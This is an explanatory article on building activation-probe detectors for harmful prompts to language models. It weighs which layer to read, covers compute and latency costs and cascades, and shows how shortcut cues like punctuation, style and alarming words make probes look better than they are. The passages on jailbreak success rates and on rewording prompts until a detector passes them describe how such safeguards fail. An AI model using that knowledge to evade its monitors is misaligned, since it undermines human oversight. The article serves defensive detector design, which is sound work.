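# Choosing Which Layer to Monitor When Building Activation-Based Harmful-Input Detectors

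## What an activation-based detector reads

An activation-based harmful-input detector is a small classifier that judges whether a prompt is harmful from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Conventional filters use the prompt's text instead, often by asking a second language model to classify it. Language models compute in steps called layers, about 30 in a small open model and 80 or more in a large one, and the detector uses the intermediate results from a chosen layer. The choice of layer affects how well the detector works, how much computation it needs and how soon it can give an answer.

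### From prompt to activations

Language models of the standard design, the transformer, first cut a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a starting list of numbers, its embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the list holds 4,096 numbers. Every layer then computes something from the current lists and adds the result to them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, a critical study of harmful-prompt detectors, write the update for one token at layer l in a form that amounts to

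h_l = h_(l−1) + attention_l + MLP_l

where h_l is the token's list after layer l. The attention part moves information between tokens, copying from the list of one token into the list of another. It works only forwards: a token receives information from the tokens before it and never from those after it, so only the end of the prompt can reflect the whole of it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network inside the layer) works on each token separately.

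Each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it, so the list is a running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream. They point out that whatever a layer writes there persists unless a later layer deletes it, which is one reason to expect neighbouring layers to give a detector similar inputs.

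The content of the residual stream for one token after one layer is an activation. A 20-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B produces 20 × 32 = 640 of them, or about 2.6 million numbers. Most detectors use a tiny part of this: one layer, and either a single token or some combination of the tokens. (Some read several layers at once.)

### The linear probe

The simplest classifier for the job is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products, adds an offset b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

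score = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To train a detector, the builder collects prompts labelled harmful or harmless, runs each through the language model and saves the activation at the chosen layer. Logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, then finds the weights w and the offset b that push the detector's output towards 1 for harmful prompts and towards 0 for harmless ones. Training leaves the language model unchanged and doesn't need much data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harmful-request probes on 450 prompts.

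The detector flags every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. The default is 0.5, where w·h + b equals zero. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless prompts and misses more harmful ones. The right value depends on the prompts as well as the probe. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test set whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. On the toxic prompts of another test set, OR-Bench, the same threshold caught between 19% and 34%, depending on the model.

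An invented example shows the arithmetic and why the layer can matter. Suppose the residual stream holds three numbers per token. At the prompt's last token, the first number is 1 if the prompt mentions poisoning and 0 if it mentions feeding. The second is 1 if the prompt asks how to stop someone. The third starts at 0, and a later layer adds 1 to it if the first two are both 1.

| Prompt | Harmful? | Earlier layer | Later layer | Score at later layer |
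|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I poison the dog? | yes | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.73 |
| How do I stop someone poisoning the dog? | no | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.27 |
| How do I feed the dog? | no | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.27 |
| How do I stop someone feeding the dog? | yes | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.73 |

At the later layer, the weights w = (2, 2, −4) and the offset b = −1 give a total of +1 for both harmful prompts and −1 for both harmless ones, so the default threshold sorts all four correctly. At the earlier layer, no choice of weights and offset can do this. Sorting the harmful prompts correctly requires w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. But sorting the harmless ones correctly requires b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be negative, which makes the same sum negative.

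The first two numbers already determine the answer at the earlier layer, but recovering it there takes a more complicated rule than a weighted sum. The later layer made the answer *linearly readable*, meaning that a weighted sum and a threshold can recover it.

### What to expect at each depth

The practice of putting a linear probe on every layer and comparing the results goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which likened probes to thermometers that take measurements at many points in a network without disturbing it. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), reports that researchers were training classifiers on the internal representations of text models at about the same time or slightly earlier. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error rate fell from 94% after the first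 block of layers to 31% after the last, with almost no increases along the way. They explained that a later layer can't contain more information about the input than the layers before it, but can hold that information in a form that is easier to use.

That steady improvement may not carry over to harmful prompts. ResNet-50's training pushes its last layer to make those image classes linearly separable. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so its last layer may not be the easiest place to read whether a request is harmful.

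The usual expectation about what a language model's layers do at different depths comes from work such as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark's *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, then used the resulting damage and other measurements to hypothesise stages of processing. In their hypothesis, the earliest layers join word pieces into words and names. The next layers build up features from context, and this is where probes improve most. From about halfway, the model converts those features into candidates for the next token, and the last layer sharpens the choice. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) provides some newer support for the first stage, tracing the joining of English word pieces in Llama2-7B to layer 1.

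In this picture, an early layer (in the first third of the depth) would represent the word "poison", a middle layer would represent what the request is about, and the last few would mostly represent how the reply begins. That favours reading a layer between the early ones and the last few. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found something similar on 32 general text tasks, such as classification and clustering. An intermediate layer, often near mid-depth, beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average. Builders of harmful-input probes have also chosen layers in this range. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reads three recent open models at about two thirds of their depth, on the grounds that malicious and benign prompts are easiest to separate linearly there.

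This evidence supports only a fairly weak prior. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages fuzzy, their models are small by current standards, and Skean and colleagues did not test harm detection. The prior also doesn't fit easily with a result from Wang and colleagues, who trained probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models. Even the first-layer probes reached 94% to 98% accuracy on prompts from the same sources as the training data, within six points of the middle-layer probes. On harmful prompts from a new source, the probes at all three depths recognised only 23% to 46%. The most likely explanation is that the probes relied on vocabulary and phrasing for the familiar prompts, since simple word-count classifiers did nearly as well there. If so, probes can do well on this kind of test using the words alone, and their accuracy is weak evidence about which layer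 represents harm.

### Readable and used

A good probe score at some layer shows that the information is linearly readable there, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov's review treats this as a main limitation of probing. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to remove it and check whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with grammatical properties in the language model BERT. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was uncorrelated with how much the model's word predictions depended on that property.

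The same split appears in safety research. Foo and Lee (2026) studied a 28-layer speech-capable model in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. At layer 8, harmful and benign requests were already almost perfectly separable. Removing the separating direction from that layer barely changed the model's tendency to refuse, while doing the same at layer 16 changed it about 70 times as much. Layer 8 may matter more than that ratio suggests, since later layers could compensate when only one layer is altered. Still, no one could have predicted the ratio from the probe scores. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) report a comparable mismatch in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a probe that detects true statements. The internal features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with the features that drove the model's output.

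This gap can be an advantage for detection. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case. Further training on innocuous data, such as general instructions, often makes a chat model refuse fewer harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained probes on eight original models and applied them, unchanged, to 138 further-trained versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. The separation was easy because the harmless requests were mostly everyday instructions. But the difficulty was the same before and after the further training, so the comparison still shows that a detector can keep working after the model's own refusals have failed.

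A detector needs information it can read from the activations, whether or not the model uses that information. An experiment that finds the layer refusal depends on therefore doesn't necessarily find the best layer to read. A high probe score also doesn't predict how the model will respond to the prompt.

### Scoring a detector

Comparisons between layers often use two measures. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC requires no threshold, which is convenient when comparing dozens of probes. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason for using it to compare probes across every layer of four models.

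An operator has to set a threshold, usually a strict one, because nearly all traffic is harmless. The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate measures performance under that constraint. To compute it, one sets the threshold so that it flags only, say, 1% of harmless prompts, then measures the share of harmful prompts that score above it.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful prompts when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose the totals w·h + b, before they are converted to the 0-to-1 range, are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. For distributions like these, Tsatsos gives the formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d′ = 2, the AUROC is 0.92. But to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the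 threshold must be 2.33, which is above the mean for harmful prompts, so the detector catches only 37% of them. In a batch of 10,000 prompts with 100 harmful among them, it would catch 37 harmful prompts, miss 63 and flag 99 harmless ones.

The shapes of the harmful and harmless score distributions matter as well as the distance between them. If 5 harmless prompts in every 100 outscored all the harmful ones, AUROC could be as high as 0.95 while the detection rate at 1% false positives was zero. Two layers with equal AUROC can therefore have very different detection rates at the same false-positive rate.

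Real detectors show the same gap. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage, a broader target than harmful requests. The design they chose averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model they tried as a classifier detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such probes are better used as a first filter that flags conversations for closer review than as a standalone monitor that acts on users directly.

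A builder chooses a layer based on accuracy, compute, delay and resistance to evasion. McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of 80 in the serving model, the one already answering the user, so obtaining the activations took no extra compute. A detector that reads a separate monitor model has to run every layer up to the one it reads. Delay also grows with depth, because each layer must wait for the one before it to finish. If a user keeps rewording a harmful request until the detector passes it, detectors at some layers may be easier to fool than those at others.

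## What each depth costs in compute and delay

Reading a deeper layer of the serving model adds no compute, because that model runs all its layers anyway. A separate monitor model has to run only as far as the layer the probe reads, so choosing a deeper layer can add a lot of compute.

### Probing the serving model

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the d numbers in an activation, which takes about 2d arithmetic operations per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, that is about 8,192 operations. The model itself needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion. The probe therefore adds about one part in two million to the model's compute, whether it reads layer 12 or layer 31. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes detectors that Anthropic built for its own models, reports that a probe on all 46 layers of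 a larger model would need only about 377,000 operations per token.

Copying activations out of the server can add more delay than running the probe. Serving software schedules the graphics processor's work in advance, and interrupting that schedule to copy an activation slows the whole server. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, present a library designed to avoid such interruptions. It slowed batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8% and live serving by about 6% on average, while existing tools with similar access added 2 to 15 times as much delay. A detector that reads one layer should add less delay than this library did, because it moves far less data. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, ran up to 1,000 probes at once beside Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model from Google. When the probes read only layer 20 at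 the last token, every type of probe they tried reduced throughput only slightly.

### Cutting off a separate monitor

Some operators can't probe the serving model, for instance because they reach it through another company's interface. Others want to screen a prompt before the serving model processes it. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives both as reasons for using a standalone detector.

A monitor doesn't have to produce text, so the operator can delete every layer above the one the probe reads. The layers are all about the same size, and running the first k of L layers takes roughly k/L of the full cost. As an illustration, take a monitor with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, which needs about 16 billion operations per token:

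- up to layer 12: 12/32 × 16 billion = 6 billion operations per token
- up to layer 21: 21/32 × 16 billion = 10.5 billion operations per token

Monitoring at layer 21 takes 75% more compute than monitoring at layer 12, on every prompt. The operator could instead run a complete model with 3 billion parameters for the 6 billion operations per token that layer 12 requires, or one with about 5 billion parameters for the 10.5 billion that layer 21 requires. A fair test of a truncated monitor should therefore include a smaller complete model that uses the same amount of compute.

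The k/L rule is reasonably accurate in practice. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) reports that cutting monitors off at about half depth multiplied throughput by 1.84 for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.95 for a 27-billion-parameter model, with some loss of quality.

It is harder to determine how much detection quality a cut loses. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) reported an early, encouraging result in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, using a method they called Layer Enhanced Classification. They cut several small models at each layer in turn and trained a linear classifier on the output of the remaining layers. One of the models was Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta had trained to label unsafe content. With 12 of its 32 layers, it reached an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.94 with all 32. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct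 with the share of unsafe prompts caught. The cut model kept 37.5% of the layers but 42% of the parameters, because it still needs the table of token embeddings. Looking up an embedding takes almost no compute, so compute per token still falls to about 37.5% of the full model's.

However, the test was too easy to show that the deleted layers were useless. The unsafe prompts came from a safety benchmark, and the safe ones came from ordinary chats that had already passed a filter. A model with half a billion parameters also scored 0.95 on the test, using 5 of its 24 layers. As with the first-layer probes of Wang and colleagues, vocabulary may have been enough to distinguish the unsafe prompts from the safe ones.

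*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) provides a harder test, although it classifies records of AI agents' tool use rather than single prompts. The monitor is the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. Jiao and Anderson expect that stopping after layer 22 would save 14/36 of the computation, about 39%, but they didn't time it. A detector that combined layers up to 22 scored 85.3 on macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, out of 100), against 86.2 for one that could use every layer.

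In their timings, the monitor took 40 ms per record at full depth. A conventional guard model of the same size, which writes its verdict as text, took 53 ms when the verdict was two tokens long and 215 ms when it averaged 13. Truncating the monitor's model at layer 22 might reduce the 40 ms to about 24 ms. For someone replacing a guard that writes long verdicts, most of the time saved comes from not generating text, rather than from truncation.

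With early exit, a monitor stops at an earlier layer only when it is confident, rather than stopping at the same layer for every prompt. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested this on a 28-layer model that chooses between options, though not specifically on safety decisions. The model stopped at layer 20 if the probability of its top option passed a threshold, and otherwise ran to the end. On inputs like those used to set the threshold, it ran 20.4 layers on average and changed 0.8% of its decisions. On public test sets it changed no decisions but ran 26.3 layers on average, so it skipped only 6% of the layers instead of 27%. A harmful-input detector may behave similarly, since live traffic rarely resembles the builder's own data. Measuring the average depth on real prompts would therefore give a better estimate of the compute early exit saves.

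### Stopping the serving model early

A detector on the serving model could also save compute by stopping a harmful prompt's processing partway through the layers. The saving is tiny because it applies only to prompts the operator blocks. Stopping at layer 12 of 32 skips 62.5% of the prefill, the pass that processes the whole prompt before the model produces its first token. If the operator blocks 0.1% of prompts, this saves 0.1% × 62.5%, or about 0.06%, of prefill compute across all traffic. Stopping at layer 21 saves about 0.03%.

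The best-known early design of this kind is *EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024), where EEG stands for Early Exit Generation. At each layer, the detector checks whether the prompt's activation is closer to the average for harmful prompts that the model had refused or to the average for benign ones. It counts how many of the first 75% of layers are closer to the harmful average, and refuses the prompt if the count exceeds a threshold (11 of 24 layers for Llama 2, 12 for Vicuna). Across ten kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), the average success rate fell from 87% to 8% on Vicuna and from 27% to 6% on Llama 2. But the share of benign prompts that Vicuna answered also fell, from 96% to 89%, and that loss would matter far more to an operator than any saving in compute.

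Zhao and colleagues estimate that their classifiers add 8.37% to the model's computation, and that the refusals they trigger save nearly as much. Neither estimate is reliable. The first leaves out the multiplications by the model's weights, which make up most of its computation. At two operations per parameter per token, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 7 trillion operations to handle their average prompt of 47 tokens and reply of 463. The 6 million operations they attribute to the classifiers are about a millionth of that. The estimated saving assumes that the detector refuses 7.5% of prompts, as it did on a test set with many toxic prompts.

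Almost all of that saving comes from skipping the reply, which is possible with a detector at any layer. Skipping the last quarter of the layers on a 47-token prompt saves as much compute as processing 12 tokens, compared with 463 tokens for skipping the reply.

### When the score arrives

Suppose a 32-layer model takes 400 ms for prefill, split equally among its layers. Layer 12 finishes at 12/32 × 400 = 150 ms and layer 21 at about 263 ms. The first token appears only after 400 ms, so a detector at either layer can score the input in time to block the reply before the user sees any of it. If the detector only blocks replies, the choice between these layers doesn't change how long the user waits.

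An earlier score helps when it triggers something slow. Suppose flagged prompts go to a second classifier, running on other hardware, that takes 200 ms, and the reply has to wait for its verdict:

| Layer read | Score ready | Second check finished | Extra wait before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 150 ms | 350 ms | none |
| 21 | 263 ms | 463 ms | 63 ms |
| 32 | 400 ms | 600 ms | 200 ms |

Only flagged prompts are delayed. If an operator sends 5% of traffic to the second classifier, choosing layer 21 over layer 12 would delay that 5% by 63 ms, which seems acceptable if layer 21 is noticeably more accurate.

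The other use for an early score is to abandon a long prompt before the server finishes processing it. Current serving software makes that difficult. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library for running probes inside vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. vLLM schedules a whole step of work, usually shared among several users' requests, before it checks whether to abort any of them. A layer-12 score ready at 150 ms therefore can't stop the prompt until the step ends at 400 ms, the same time a layer-21 score would stop it. In some configurations the probe receives the activations only after the step is over, so the early layer's score is not available any sooner than the later layer's.

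Khatri's library can run a probe inline, where the server waits for the result and can abort the request, or asynchronously, where the probe works through a queue without slowing the reply. Inline probes have to be fast because on vLLM a slow one can hold up every request in the step.

Servers also commonly split long prompts into chunks, a technique called chunked prefill. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) explains that at each step the server first continues the replies already in progress, then uses the remaining capacity for one chunk of a waiting prompt. This keeps a long prompt from stalling other users' replies, but the first token of its own reply arrives somewhat later.

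Suppose a model processes a prompt of 8,192 tokens in four chunks of 2,048, and each chunk takes 400 ms. (In reality later chunks take longer, since their tokens have more text to attend to.) A probe on the last token has to wait for the fourth chunk, which starts at 1,200 ms. Its score is ready at 1,350 ms from layer 12 or 1,463 ms from layer 21, and the first output token follows at 1,600 ms. In a single pass of 1,600 ms, the layer 12 score would be ready at 600 ms, so chunking cuts its lead over the first output token from 1,000 ms to 250 ms.

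Chunked prefill can save compute when the probe scores every token. If a prompt is split into four equal chunks and the harmful passage is in the first, the server can drop the other three and save three quarters of the prompt's prefill. The saving then depends more on where the harmful text is than on which layer the probe reads.

Schedulers may again change when a layer's activations are ready. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) proposes dividing the prefill into groups of layers instead of chunks of tokens, with 16 groups for a prompt of 8,192 tokens. In a 32-layer model, each group would hold two layers, so the layer-12 activations for the whole prompt would be ready after 6 of the 16 steps, and the server could abort then.

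A separate monitor can run in parallel with the prefill, and adds no delay if it finishes first. If the operator holds each prompt until the monitor has checked it, the user waits for the monitor's full running time. For a monitor that takes 100 ms to run all 32 layers, the wait is about 38 ms at layer 12 and 66 ms at layer 21.

### Anthropic's comparison of costs

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of these options. Anthropic had been guarding its models with separate classifiers, and using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running the model. The paper examines how much of that expense an operator could avoid by reusing the serving model's activations. It covers only prompts, partly because input tokens make up most of the tokens a model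 processes.

The researchers trained every detector on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. Many were disguised with jailbreak templates, ciphers or other languages. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 dangerous questions, some in disguises absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts from people paid to attack an earlier system. The harmless test prompts included many borderline ones. The score was a version of AUROC that covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives strict thresholds more weight than in ordinary AUROC.

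The comparison included three linear probes. One averaged the activations over all tokens. Another scored each token and took the maximum of a moving average of those scores. The third appended a question about biological harm to the prompt and read the last token of that suffix. The researchers also retrained a copy of the serving model's final layer as a classifier, which shares all the earlier layers with the original. As baselines, they trained complete smaller models from the same family, labelled XS to L.

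| Detector | Cost as % of serving model | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.1 (illustrative) | below XS |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1 (illustrative) | between S and M |
| Suffix probe | 3 | between S and M |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25 (illustrative) | about level with L |
| XS model | 0.6 | above the averaging probe |
| S model | 2 | just below the two better probes |
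| M model | 9 | just above the two better probes |
| L model | 25 | close to the full-size classifier |

Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential, so the compute figures marked illustrative are stand-ins. The ranking doesn't depend on them, because a linear probe or a single extra layer clearly takes less compute than a separate model of any useful size. The two better probes did about as well as a model 2% of the serving model's size while adding almost no compute. The single retrained layer matched a model a quarter of the serving model's size. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller models might have done better with more training.

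In early experiments, the quality of linear probes stayed high right up to the final layer, which is evidence against the expectation that the last layers are poor places to detect harm, at least for Claude 3 Sonnet, the model tested. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of just one gave no clear improvement beyond the variation between runs, and each retrained layer is an extra layer to run. The illustrative 4.25% overhead would fit 3% for the suffix plus one layer of an 80-layer model. On that reading, the overhead for 16 layers would be about 23%.

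The suffix probe and the retrained layer can both delay the first token, because the serving model has to process the added question. The averaging and moving-average probes need no extra pass, and the small separate models can run in parallel.

### Cascades and the value of a better layer

A detector as cheap as a probe can screen all traffic and send only suspicious prompts to an expensive classifier. This arrangement is called a cascade, and it is the role McKenzie and colleagues recommended for their probes. Harmful prompts are rare, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost from the harmless ones:

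total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the first stage, C₂ that of the second, and f the share of harmless prompts the first stage passes on. In their tests the second stage was a classifier as large as the serving model, so C₂ was 100%. With a moving-average probe in front and f at 5%, the total is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%.

The best first stages were the moving-average probe and the single retrained layer. Each brought total compute to less than a tenth of what running the large classifier on every prompt would take, without a significant loss in performance. The probe was better when the total was below 5% of that compute, because the retrained layer uses 4.25% by itself. By the formula, a 5% total lets the retrained layer pass on only 0.75% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for the probe.

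Some cascades scored slightly higher than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different mistakes, so the probe filtered out some harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged. They didn't test the cascades against attackers who knew about the probe, and a harmful prompt that the probe misses never reaches the classifier.

Anthropic has since run such a cascade on live traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built one from two separate models. The first stage was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. It accounted for about 77% of the total compute, which matches the formula's 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10). Replacing it with a probe on the serving model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed nearly all of the first stage's compute. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic in December 2025, and the system used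 about 40 times less compute than running the previous single classifier on all traffic. The formula explains a factor of 18 (1/0.055), and second-stage models that use less compute probably explain most of the rest. This system checks replies as well as prompts, so the figures don't carry over exactly to a detector for inputs.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also discusses cascades. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) builds a cascade into the probe itself, so the probe does extra calculations only for uncertain inputs.

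The same formula can be used to compare layers. Suppose the second stage is a 70-billion-parameter model, which uses 140 billion operations per token, and the first stage is the truncated 8-billion-parameter monitor from earlier. Reading layer 21 instead of layer 12 adds 4.5 billion operations per token. To offset this, the monitor must send at least 3.2 percentage points fewer harmless prompts to the second stage when it reads layer 21, while catching as many harmful ones (4.5/140 = 3.2%).

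On the serving model, probing a deeper layer adds no extra compute. Each probe uses a few thousand operations per token at either layer, while lowering f by one percentage point saves 1.4 billion. Any real advantage in accuracy should therefore decide the choice, unless the operator needs the earlier score to hide the delay of a second check. The operator has to measure f on harmless prompts that resemble their own traffic, since a test set full of borderline prompts will overstate it.

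## Choosing the prompts on which layers are compared

Which layer looks better can depend on the prompts used to compare them. With only the first section's questions about poisoning and feeding the dog, the earlier layer would have looked as good as the later one, but the two questions about stopping someone revealed the difference.

Harmless test prompts that look unlike the harmful ones are *easy negatives*. Those that closely resemble harmful prompts are *hard negatives*.

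### The same models on easy and hard prompts

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, ran the same layer comparison on an easy test and a hard one, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The easy test used harmful prompts from AdvBench, a list of blunt harmful instructions, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The hard test used prompts of both types from XSTest, whose unsafe prompts are small edits of its safe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

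They ran the prompts through two open models and trained a logistic regression probe on the last token's activations at every layer. They scored each layer in English by testing its probes on prompts left out of training.

| Model | Best layer, easy test | English AUROC | Best layer, hard test | English AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 of 28 | 1.000 | 23 of 28 | 0.997 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 20 of 32 | 0.998 |

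Aya's best layer was layer 3 (9% of the depth) on the easy test and layer 20 (63%) on the harder one. A truncated monitor that stopped at layer 3 would use less than a sixth of the compute of one that stopped at layer 20, so a builder with only the easy test would mistakenly think they could save that compute.

Balani and Panda also tested how well prompt length alone separated the two classes. Token count gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy test and 0.534 (close to chance) on the hard one.

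The exact positions of the peaks may be noise. Each test contains 200 × 250 = 50,000 pairings of a harmful prompt with a harmless one, and an AUROC of 0.997 means that about 150 of them are in the wrong order. By a standard approximation, the sampling error of such a score is about 0.003. The error on a difference between two layers is smaller, because both are tested on the same prompts, but the differences near the top must be tiny too. On the easy test, several layers may have tied at 1.000. Software that looks for a maximum often returns the first one it finds, which would shift the easy peak towards the early layers. Balani and Panda give neither the scores of the other layers nor a rule for ties. They don't report how layer 13 of Qwen did on the hard prompts, and if it scored 0.995, there would be little reason to use a deeper layer.

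The peak moved later in both models, but that would happen about one time in four if the positions were random. The harmful prompts also changed between the tests, so the shift can't be attributed to the harmless prompts alone.

Balani and Panda wrongly describe the hard test's 200 harmful prompts as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", which would leave the probe nothing harmful to detect. In *XSTest*, the original description of the test, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report writing 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, then editing them into 200 clearly unsafe ones. Six types have one unsafe prompt for every safe one, and the other four have one for every two, which gives 150 + 50 = 200. Balani and Panda's counts match this split, so the mistake is probably only in their wording.

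### What a shallow layer can pick up

A shift like this fits the usual expectation that a model needs more layers to work out intent than topic, length or phrasing. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) gives this explanation and some evidence for it. Across 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public moderation dataset, the average score of harmful prompts along a "harm direction" rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for benign prompts stayed near zero. But the harmful and benign prompts weren't matched, so the rise could reflect growing evidence of topic rather than intent.

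Sometimes the shortcut is a single punctuation mark. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) also used AdvBench and Alpaca, and found that every AdvBench prompt in the copy used ended with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt ended with punctuation. Checking for a final full stop separated the datasets with an AUROC above 0.99. A length check like Balani and Panda's would miss this, and any layer that carries information about punctuation at the last token would score very well. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation before training any probes.

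The most direct evidence of what probes learn comes from Wang and colleagues, whose probes did well on familiar sources and badly on new ones. They asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Last-layer probes classified at least 98% of the original prompts correctly but only 8% to 37% of the cleaned ones, flagging the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% in the cases tested. The probes had evidently learned the style of instruction in the malicious datasets.

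They had learned alarming words as well. On XSTest's safe prompts, the false positive rate was 40% to 80%.

The three models that Wang and colleagues tested could recognise harm, at least when a prompt's intent was fairly obvious. When asked directly whether such prompts were harmful, they answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The probes had never needed to learn intent, because style and vocabulary were enough to separate their training data.

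The threshold may also explain part of the failure on new sources. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can collapse even if harmful prompts still mostly score higher than harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in 12 small models and tested them on HarmBench, a different set of harmful prompts. The probes kept an average AUROC of 0.96 when separating HarmBench prompts from Alpaca prompts.

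Layers that perform about equally on familiar sources can also differ on a new one. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the middle and last layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the two scored within 0.1 points of each other on familiar prompts. On AdvBench, which was new to both, the middle-layer probe recognised 32% of the harmful prompts and the last-layer probe 42%. In the other two models, the middle-layer probe stayed slightly ahead.

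### Matching harmful and harmless prompts

Alarming words in the harmless prompts aren't enough to make a test hard. Llorente-Saguer's probes separated HarmBench from XSTest's safe prompts slightly better than from Alpaca, with an average AUROC of 0.979 compared with 0.961. XSTest's safe prompts are hard negatives for the unsafe prompts edited from them, but a probe can still use differences in topic and style to separate them from harmful prompts from another source.

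Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured how much the pairing matters. Language models drafted 450 pairs of requests, and Schwarz reviewed each pair by hand. The two requests in a pair share a topic and have a similar form, but only one asks for harmful help. For example, one might ask for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analysing the program after an attack.

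Schwarz trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes separated held-out AdvBench prompts from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999, but their AUROC on the main set of 70 matched pairs was only 0.701 to 0.860. At thresholds intended to catch 95% of harmful prompts, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts but 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the matched pairs. An operator who had tested only on XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms.

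As a control, Schwarz trained classifiers on the same easy data using only the words or letter sequences of the prompts. They scored 0.976 to 0.987 on the easy test, almost as well as the probes, but only 0.535 to 0.567 on the matched pairs. The activations therefore contained some useful information beyond vocabulary, but not enough for a usable detector.

The low scores don't show that Schwarz read the wrong layers. Probes trained on matched pairs, in three of the models, reached 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs left out of their training, reading layers slightly below or around mid-depth. The distinction was linearly readable there, and the original training data hadn't taught the probes to use it. (A word-based classifier trained on the same pairs also reached 0.955, so even carefully matched prompts contain verbal cues.)

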